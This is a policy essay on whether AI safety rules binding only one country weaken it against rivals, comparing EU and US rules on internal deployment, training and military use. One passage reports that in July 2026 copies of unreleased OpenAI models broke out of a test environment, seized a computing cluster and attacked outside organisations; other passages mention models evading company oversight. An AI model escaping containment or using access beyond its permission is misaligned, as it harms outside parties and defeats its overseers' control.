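# Where the race objection to unilateral AI safety rules retains force

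## The race objection and the activities that market rules do not reach

The race objection, also called the unilateral-handicap objection, holds that AI safety rules that bind only one country's developers slow those developers and help their rivals abroad. Most versions concern the United States and China. Critics can raise the objection against almost any proposal to regulate the most advanced AI models, from a reporting duty to a halt in training.

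Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The rule costs the home country's developers time, money or staff.
2. The rival does not bear the same cost.
3. The home country's lead therefore shrinks. (The lead is the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can do now.)
4. The lost lead does more harm than the rule prevents.

A defender of safety rules can deny any of these steps. Step 2 fails wherever there is reciprocity, meaning that the rival bears the same restriction by law, agreement or its own choice. Steps 1 and 3 are questions of fact about particular rules. Step 4 depends on how valuable a lead is.

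In Washington, even the sponsors of safety bills answer the objection in advance. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill on advanced AI on 23 July 2026. As Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he wanted rules that keep pace with the technology "without undermining American innovation" and promised that the bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI". The press release from his office likewise offered protection from catastrophe "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Supporters and opponents of such bills both seem to accept that a rule would be bad if it lost the country its lead, but they disagree about which rules would do that.

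The force of the race objection depends largely on what a rule demands, and an objection that is weak against a reporting duty may be strong against a limit on development. Some rules require only reports. Others require security, which means keeping outsiders from stealing code, research methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone who copies them has the model). Containment rules would require a developer to keep its own models within set limits, for instance by restricting access and monitoring what the models do. The most demanding proposals call for pacing, a limit on how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models grow.

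### Attaching the rule to the sale

The usual answer to the objection is a market-access rule, which every seller, foreign or domestic, must meet before selling in a country. Suppose Congress made a set of safety tests a condition of sale. American and Chinese firms would both have to run the tests or lose access to American customers, so neither could gain on the other by skipping them. Congress would need no treaty with China and no inspectors there, because Chinese firms that wanted American customers would come to the regulator themselves.

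The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, imposes duties on whoever places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) on the Union market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that these duties apply wherever the provider is based. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market there. The guidelines count many kinds of release as placing a model on the market, including a paid interface for programmers, a chatbot on a website, a phone app, and a file that anyone in the Union can download. A Chinese developer that gives away its model's weights on a public repository is therefore also a provider.

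A market-access rule can overlap with an extraterritorial rule, which applies to conduct abroad because of some link to the country that makes the rule. Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act, for example, covers systems run elsewhere if someone uses their output in the Union. Without a link such as a sale, an office or local use of a system's output, a country usually has little power over a foreign developer.

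Even for products, market rules do not fully equalize the burden on domestic and foreign firms. The rules apply only inside the regulated market, so a Chinese developer that sells only at home does not have to comply. A foreign firm can also withdraw. Under the guidelines, a developer abroad that clearly rules out distribution in the Union avoids the duties, which pass to whoever builds its model into a European product. Despite these gaps, the answer to the race objection mostly holds for products, because a firm that wants customers in the regulated market has to meet its rules.

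### When there is no sale

Suppose a US rule requires three months of testing before a model goes on sale. An American and a Chinese developer that both want to sell a chatbot to Americans must both wait. The effect is different if each developer uses its new model only internally, to write code and run experiments for the next model, and the US extends the rule to cover that use. The American firm must wait three months, but the Chinese firm can start immediately. The US cannot enforce the rule by denying the Chinese firm access to the American market, because the firm is not trying to sell the model there. If the American firm had a six-month lead, it may now have a three-month lead.

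The example is crude, since it assumes that the delay shortens the lead by its full length. But it isolates the problem, which is that the rival no longer has the incentive that made it comply, even though the rule and its burden on the American firm are the same.

Three activities fit this description.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, including models it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work. In-house models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with permissions no customer would get, such as editing the company's code or launching training runs. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, matters most here because it may speed up everything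 the developer does next. Internal deployment is not new. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, as *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes.

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. It usually begins with one large pre-training run on a large amount of data, followed by shorter rounds of adjustment. Lawmakers measure training by the processing power it uses, called compute, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training happens before a model is sold, and a developer can train a model without ever selling it.

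Military use is the use of AI by armed forces, or by others on their behalf, for military, defence or national-security purposes. Armies buy from contractors, so military use may well involve a purchase. But a Chinese company can supply the Chinese army without access to the American market, and the American government cannot set the terms on which that army buys.

### What European law reaches

Military use is the simplest case in Europe. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Nothing in the Act therefore governs what a European army does with a purely military system. The Act's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion on the EU treaty and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The word "exclusively" can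 be hard to apply, though. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, points to the practical difficulty of telling national security from public security, and on a natural reading a model that also has civilian customers stays under the Act for its civilian uses.

Paragraph 8 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts research, testing and development of a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission's public guide, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption similarly but also lists prototyping.

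*Recital 97*, part of the explanatory text at the head of the EU AI Act, seems both to exempt and to cover a frontier laboratory's model that is used only in-house. It says that the duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer places the model on the market. It then exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable ones, should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

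The Commission's guidelines treat some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. Their examples include use in processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union. This would probably cover a company that runs its customer service on a model it has never released. It is less clear whether this also covers a company that uses a model to build its next one. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment, and they do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the law.

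Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case that the Act covers internal deployment, while granting that the question is open. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A model can do little on its own, so a developer that wants to use it must connect it to tools, computers and data, which turns it into a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts it into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo also argues that if the Act left out in-house general-purpose models, it would cover the weaker specialised systems inside a company but not the strongest ones.

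The main obstacle is Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a developer makes and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. It is unclear whether a model that designs other models qualifies. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product research when it serves to develop or scale up a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception or the inner workings of neural networks would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training pipeline would not. This reading is reasonable, but it relies on a law about chemicals, and no court has adopted it.

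Another phrase in the definition, "in the Union", may matter more for the race objection. If Pistillo is right on every point, the Act would cover an American laboratory's internal use of a system where its engineers in, say, Dublin work with it, or where someone in the Union uses the output. It would not obviously cover the same laboratory's automated research in California, and it would not cover a Chinese laboratory's automated research in Hangzhou. The wide reading therefore closes a gap in European oversight but does not produce reciprocity.

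The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the Act's wording. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess and reduce such risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must also describe how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models.

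On paper, that covers both training and internal use, but the coverage is narrower in practice. Signatories set their own risk tiers and decide for themselves what is acceptable. As Kwon and Casper point out, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places it on the market, so for a model kept internal, the regulator mainly sees a general description of the company's procedures. A developer that has signed nothing and sells nothing in Europe has made no promise. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

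### What American law reaches

The United States has no general federal statute of this kind. The closest equivalents are two state laws. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) followed that December. Kwon and Casper find that the two laws are nearly identical on internal use and cover it more explicitly than European law does.

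Both statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they require the public report on a new model only when that happens. Internal use carries separate duties. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, and its safety incident reports must note any link to internal use. California allows fifteen days for an ordinary incident report, and New York allows seventy-two hours. SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts the internal-use reports from public-records requests.

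None of this requires a sale or permission. A Californian developer may train any model it likes and use it in-house the same day, as long as it follows its own framework and files its summaries. Both laws put their duties on developers, so neither covers what the armed forces do with a model once they have it.

The larger of the two federal bills, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It too defines deployment as supply to third parties, and it covers internal use separately. A large developer would have to register before it could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. It would also have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, undergo a yearly audit, and send the Department of Commerce a summary of internal-use risks about every three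 months. The biggest developers would also have to retain a licensed outside assessor, whose remit would include internal use.

The revenue threshold leaves a narrow loophole for developers that sell nothing. A developer counts as large only if, over three years, it and its affiliates spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spends several billion dollars of its investors' money but has no sales therefore does not count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents within seventy-two hours, but the registration, audit and quarterly summary requirements would not apply. A rich company's subsidiary does not escape these requirements, because the parent's revenue counts.

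According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend development, deployment or internal use of a model if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and a violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The race objection applies most directly to this provision because it is the one among the American texts that could stop a training run. The bill treats military use differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and a developer that supplies a model in confidence for national-security reasons may delay its public report, though Commerce must still receive it.

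The second bill is shorter and simpler in scope, with no revenue test and no reference to a sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would cover anyone who "develops or trains" a model that Commerce has designated as a possible danger to national security or public safety. The developer would have seven days to report, for example, a theft of weights, a model's attempt to evade human control outside a test, or evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research. The last item is a rare case of a legislature addressing automated AI research by name. However, the bill would only require developers to report, and governments could not use what they learn to regulate the developer who reported it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to security or safety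 risks.

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists Obernolte's bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's as introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would bar states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53 and RAISE, and the federal version of internal-use reporting would take their place.

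### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compare the EU framework, the two state laws and an earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, and find three gaps that recur across them.

One problem is uncertainty about scope, which is clearest in the federal proposal. It would require every developer of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept its system in-house could refuse to hand these over without ever triggering the ban. The problem is milder in the state laws, but neither defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff who rely on the model, or how deeply the company has integrated it into its operations.

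The next gap is timing. Regulators tend to check a product at a fixed moment, usually its release. A system used inside a company may have no such moment, because engineers adjust it daily and give it more work as they come to trust it. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily on the company's own code through February, adding tools along the way. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself. The European Code does better because it ties reassessment to changes in capability, but the developer still judges whether a change is material.

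Kwon and Casper also describe a circular information problem. A regulator can learn about a public model from user complaints, outside research and press coverage, but has no such evidence about an internal model. To demand documents, the regulator must already know that a company has a system within the law's scope, which it would need the documents to find out. New York's registration duty helps a regulator identify which companies to ask but does not reveal what those companies run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where a company submits its trial plans before the trial begins.

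Their method, a close reading of legal texts, can find gaps that a company could exploit but not whether any company has done so. The gaps weaken the race objection while they stay open, but closing them could strengthen it. For now, the American duties on internal use require little more than paperwork, and a developer can hardly claim that it lost the lead by writing four summaries a year. To close the gaps, a legislature would need firm definitions, fresh assessments as a model changes, and inspectors with access to the building. Those measures could take significant time, and a Chinese laboratory would face none of them. Information about internal use is also harder to get across a border, which is one reason verification matters so much to any agreement with a rival.

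### Training a model to sell and training one to keep

A market-access rule can cover training, even though training resembles internal use in that it happens in private and before any sale. The rule can hold a seller accountable for how the product was made, just as an inspector at a port may ask a food importer what happened on the farm.

The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers during training if they intend to sell in the EU. The Commission's guidelines date the start of a model's life from the beginning of the large pre-training run. A provider should estimate the compute before that run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold for systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean well before training ends. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. When the model reaches the market, the provider must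 have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These duties apply to a Chinese developer that intends to sell in Paris, even if it trains the model entirely in China. A legislature could add other conditions of sale, for example that the seller protected the weights during training or tested the model at set points along the way. Because these conditions would apply to every seller, the race objection to them would be no stronger than it is to any other product rule.

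Market rules do not reach a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops one, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The early notification duty makes sense only for a developer that expects to do so. A laboratory outside the Union that trains a model for its own research, with no plan to sell it, has no reason to notify the Commission. American rules on training would bind an American laboratory in that position because it is present in the country, but they would have no comparable power over a Chinese one.

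Real developers do not always fit one of these two cases. A company may keep a model in-house for half a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and then release it. The sale brings the training under the rule, but by then the company has already used the model for six months. A company may also never sell its best model but use it to produce a weaker one for customers, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's ability. The Commission deliberately reads the word "model" broadly, partly because techniques such as distillation blur the line between one model and the next, and signatories to the European Code are asked how they will use other AI models in further development. A seller might therefore have to disclose something about the unsold parent model. But the seller would largely decide how much to say, and no European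 or American official could inspect a parent model on servers in China.

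## The case that the objection holds for internal use and training

The race objection to rules on internal use and training has three premises: the home country cannot impose the rule on its rival, it has trouble seeing whether the rival is holding back, and a delay now may grow into a larger one later because developers use internal models to build the next ones. The first premise is already clear where nothing is sold, but the other two need more support.

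### Why a rival's restraint is hard to see

If China promised to restrain its own laboratories, the promise would help the United States only if American officials could check that China was keeping it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that published a report on automated AI research in 2026, expects any such agreement to need stronger ways for each side to trust the other, because either side could gain by breaking it.

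The institute's recommendations suggest that those ways do not yet exist. It wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on Chinese laboratories, their executives and their chip suppliers, partly to learn when the laboratories break commitments on managing risk. It also wants a public-private consortium to develop verification technology and coordinate construction of a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify.

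Governments can fail to learn of serious AI incidents even in their own countries. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the institute's reading, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this. If American law can leave regulators uninformed about an incident of that size in California, American regulators will probably know much less about what a Chinese laboratory does with its models.

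### How lost time could compound

Suppose two developers each need twelve months to build a new generation of model, and one country requires its developer to test every model for three months before using it in-house. The regulated developer now takes fifteen months per generation and falls three months further behind its rival each time. Then suppose AI takes over so much of the research that a generation takes only three months to build. With the same test, the regulated developer takes six months, so its rival completes two generations in the time it takes to complete one. The test now cuts the regulated developer's speed by half, up from a fifth when a generation took twelve months to build.

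By contrast, a single three-month delay shortens the lead by three months however fast the research goes, if the rival follows the same path. But when progress is quick, each of those months means a larger difference in what the models can do.

The example overstates the loss, because a developer waiting for a test can keep working with its previous model. It also assumes that automated research shortens the time between generations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it does. In a passage of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood reproduces, Amodei described a feedback loop that may be "only 1–2 years away" from AI building its successor autonomously. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

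### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides some of the most direct evidence by measuring how the company's own researchers use AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), among research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

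The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI put success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still calls humans central to AI development and that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

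How much a 46% success rate speeds up research depends on the work left for people. Suppose every task in a laboratory takes two to four hours and staff time is the only limit. If agents finish 46% of the tasks, people must do the other 54%, so the same staff can complete at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as many tasks. For March, the figure is 1/0.77, or 1.3. Both figures are ceilings, because staff also have to check the agents' work and experiments need compute, which agents do not make more plentiful. Still, a rise in the ceiling from 1.3 to 1.85 in seven months is what someone who believes in compounding would expect.

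Other evidence supports this. The Institute for Progress cites an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety in which, given five to seven days each, models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

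### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

The compounding argument holds only if automation makes models improve faster overall, and the institute found "limited evidence" of this. Anthropic's tests of its recent Mythos models suggested a new and steeper trend, but as of August 2026, independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Fist and Khan, two of the institute's researchers, say that scarce compute or diminishing returns to research effort could keep models improving at their current rate even as AI takes over more of the tasks. Progress might also stay concentrated in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

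Epoch AI finds that the best score on its combined index of many benchmarks has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The rate is 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step "reasoning" that arrived that month. The acceleration coincided with a change in how developers built models, and it came well before agents could do half of a laboratory's short tasks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

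The evidence since August is also mixed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the new OpenAI figures, and similar ones from Google, with well-known forecasts. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time were 33 times longer than what OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times longer than what Google recorded. From June to October, OpenAI's measure also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

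Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark results as if they were office work. It is weaker evidence against compounding, since success rates in the same OpenAI data at least doubled between March and October. Epoch's August reading covers too little of the period Amodei had in mind to settle whether progress accelerated that summer. It seems well established that AI does a fast-growing share of AI research. It is much less certain how much faster this makes the models improve, or how many months of delay a limit on internal use would cause.

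### Who accepts the argument, and how far

President Trump accepts the conclusion in its broadest form. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails were possible but named none. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar but softer position, asking for "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its edge over China.

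The next day Trump went further. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as saying that China was the only one happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports Trump's view that any slowdown would squander the American lead. The hoax claim and the race claim are separate arguments. If the dangers of AI are a hoax, safety rules are pointless whether or not China follows them, and the race objection is unnecessary. The objection matters to people who think the dangers are real but doubt that one country should act alone.

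The Institute for Progress grants that enforcing rules only at home "may put US AI companies at a disadvantage" against Chinese ones, and one of its tests for a good policy is that it doesn't disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. But it still asks Congress to legislate on transparency. Many people in the industry also want restraint if others join in. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

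### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a unilateral safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, had set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

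On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the pledge. The company argued, as PC Gamer reported, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to *Business Insider* that gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

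Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes critics who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The episode shows that a developer with a strong public commitment to safety found an open-ended promise to pause too burdensome to keep alone. It is weaker evidence about countries, because Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, which an American law would also bind. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. On that reasoning, a national rule would solve the problem among American firms but leave the gap between them and China. We cannot tell from Anthropic's retreat how much of the pressure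 came from that gap.

### What a developer offers to do alone

Amodei's September essay is a useful test of the argument, because in it a developer sorts safety measures by whether it will adopt them alone. The essay called for pacing, by which Amodei meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe without stopping training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
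2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone, though it also asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The limits on pace, however, depended on others. Amodei said that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, but he did not claim the same for Anthropic slowing down alone.

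So Anthropic judged that it could let outsiders watch its training and internal work, but could not slow that work down while competitors carried on. The race objection, as Anthropic applies it to itself, therefore does not cover everything that happens before a sale. A company's offer is only a rough guide to what its country could bear, because the company may refuse a step that the country could manage, or volunteer for one that burdens the company little and earns it goodwill.

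Two months later, Amodei's position had shifted slightly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, proposed legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI, and announced that the company had taken its own first steps toward the framework. It still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first.

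OpenAI's leaders also favoured restraint that autumn. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and said that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination. Altman accepted that pacing had a downside but thought it worthwhile, so he disagreed with the last step of the race objection, which weighs the lost lead against the harm prevented.

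### Training and internal use compared

The argument is weaker for training than for internal use, because a market-access rule can cover the training of models meant for sale. For training, it applies in full only to models that stay in-house.

Training is also somewhat easier to detect than internal use. A large run occupies many chips for weeks or months, and the Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation. A laboratory that delegates more of its research to an existing model may leave much less evidence.

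The compounding premise fits internal use best, but only some kinds of it. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run experiments may reach the next model sooner, but one that uses it to draft contracts or answer customers gains little in the race. The objection would therefore have full force against a rule on automated AI research, but less against a rule on a company's other internal uses.

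A limit on training hurts a developer more than a limit on internal use in one respect, because without the training run there is no new model to use in research or sell. If the law restricts only a finished model's use inside the company, the developer can still sell access to it and earn money from its chips. The institute would base pacing on this difference, moving staff and compute away from the riskiest automated research and into safety work or wider use of existing AI. In practice the two kinds of rule will overlap, because agents already do much of the monitoring of training runs, so a limit on agents would also slow training.

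### Rules that slow work and rules that do not

The objection has little force against reporting duties, and its force against audits and tests depends on how much they cost. But a rule that makes a developer reveal something useful can help a rival without slowing anyone. The institute thinks this danger is manageable because companies in both countries probably know most of the general technical facts already, though it says some recent breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication. It recommends that companies share technical information voluntarily and that the law require them to disclose only how they manage risk.

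Conditional rules are harder to judge. The institute suggests setting thresholds in advance and shifting resources away from dangerous research only when a developer crosses one. Such a rule would barely slow a developer today, but it would take effect when automated research had become very fast, which is when a month's delay would give up the most ground.

But that is also when the rule would be most needed. The institute expects faster automated research to bring dangerous capabilities sooner and to leave people less able to oversee what the systems do. If a month of such research is too valuable to lose, then a great deal can also go wrong in that month. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to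 outweigh every other source of national strength. He also finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated, since those who warn of it seldom specify which capabilities they mean or how long the lead would last.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics also say that the industry talks about the race because it benefits from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than thirty times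 to support requests that include looser copyright rules for training data.

During the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Yet Transformer describes the bill as requiring companies to test powerful models before releasing them. The race objection is weakest against that kind of release rule.

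Transformer also questions whether China is running the same race. China's main plan for AI does not mention human-level AI and focuses on spreading the technology through the economy, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. If Chinese laboratories are not trying hard to automate their research, they gain less from an American delay. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI, and the Chinese government could change its plans faster than the United States could make up lost time.

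Companies that favour restraint also have commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf wants regulation but does not think the industry should police itself.

None of this refutes the argument. A company can profit from a claim that is true, and Transformer itself grants that some advocates are sincere. American regulators' power to bind a laboratory in Hangzhou does not depend on who makes the argument. The Institute for Progress and Bauschard, who do not sell AI models, also concede part of the case, which gives it some weight. Motive matters more where outsiders have to take a company's word for the facts, especially on compounding. OpenAI measured its own agents, Anthropic drew its own trend line, and the institute wants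 more evidence than open letters and companies' private studies.

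## The reply that safety rules cost too little to change the race

The race objection fails if a safety rule costs so little that the lead barely changes. Wilson (2024) made an early version of this reply in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*. She estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model. A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander made the same case with larger numbers and counted more of the costs.

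### Alexander's calculation

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) begins with what American safety bills called for in November 2025. SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball had similar requirements. The largest companies would have to publish their safety policies and the documents that set out how their models should behave. They would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

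Alexander priced these demands as follows:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million.
2. Training GPT-6, then a future model, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing adds a thousandth to the cost.
3. People who work at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of the cost of training.
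4. He expected safety advocates to ask next for third-party audits and for chips that report their location. He guessed that these might add another 1%.
5. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If rules make training 2% more expensive, an American developer can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, where it could otherwise have managed ten times.

Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. He did not convert the 2% into time, but if equal proportional losses of compute shorten the lead by equal amounts, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by three to six days.

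Alexander also considered that he might be badly wrong. If ten rules each added 10% to the cost of training, together they would double it. That would halve the advantage to fivefold and, by the same conversion, shorten the lead by three and a half to seven months. He accepted that costs on this scale could decide a close race.

The testing figure is a guess based on two nonprofits' budgets, but it would have to be very wrong for the error to matter. Alexander allowed about a hundred times as much money for testing as Wilson did, but his training run was also more than a hundred times as expensive, so both put testing at roughly 0.1% of the cost of training. The tenfold allowance for staff and delay is less reliable because it is based on informal conversations.

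Alexander thought some rules could do more damage. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a rule burdens thousands of small users, and Alexander believed China hoped to win by putting AI to use faster than America, even with weaker models. A rule on training or internal deployment falls on a few very rich companies, in the part of the race where America was strongest. He added that safety rules might help the United States, partly by making data centres more secure.

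### The comparison with chip exports

For readers who worry about even a 1% loss, Alexander compared safety rules with the export of American chips, using the Institute for Progress's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much. If the American government also allowed the sales of advanced chips that it was then considering, the United States would add only about twice as much.

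By Alexander's equivalence, a fall from 10 to 2 would be worth eight to seventeen months. That overstates the immediate effect, because the projections count only the chips added in one year, and China would need time to build up a larger total. Even so, a few days is so much less than many months that the comparison holds even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

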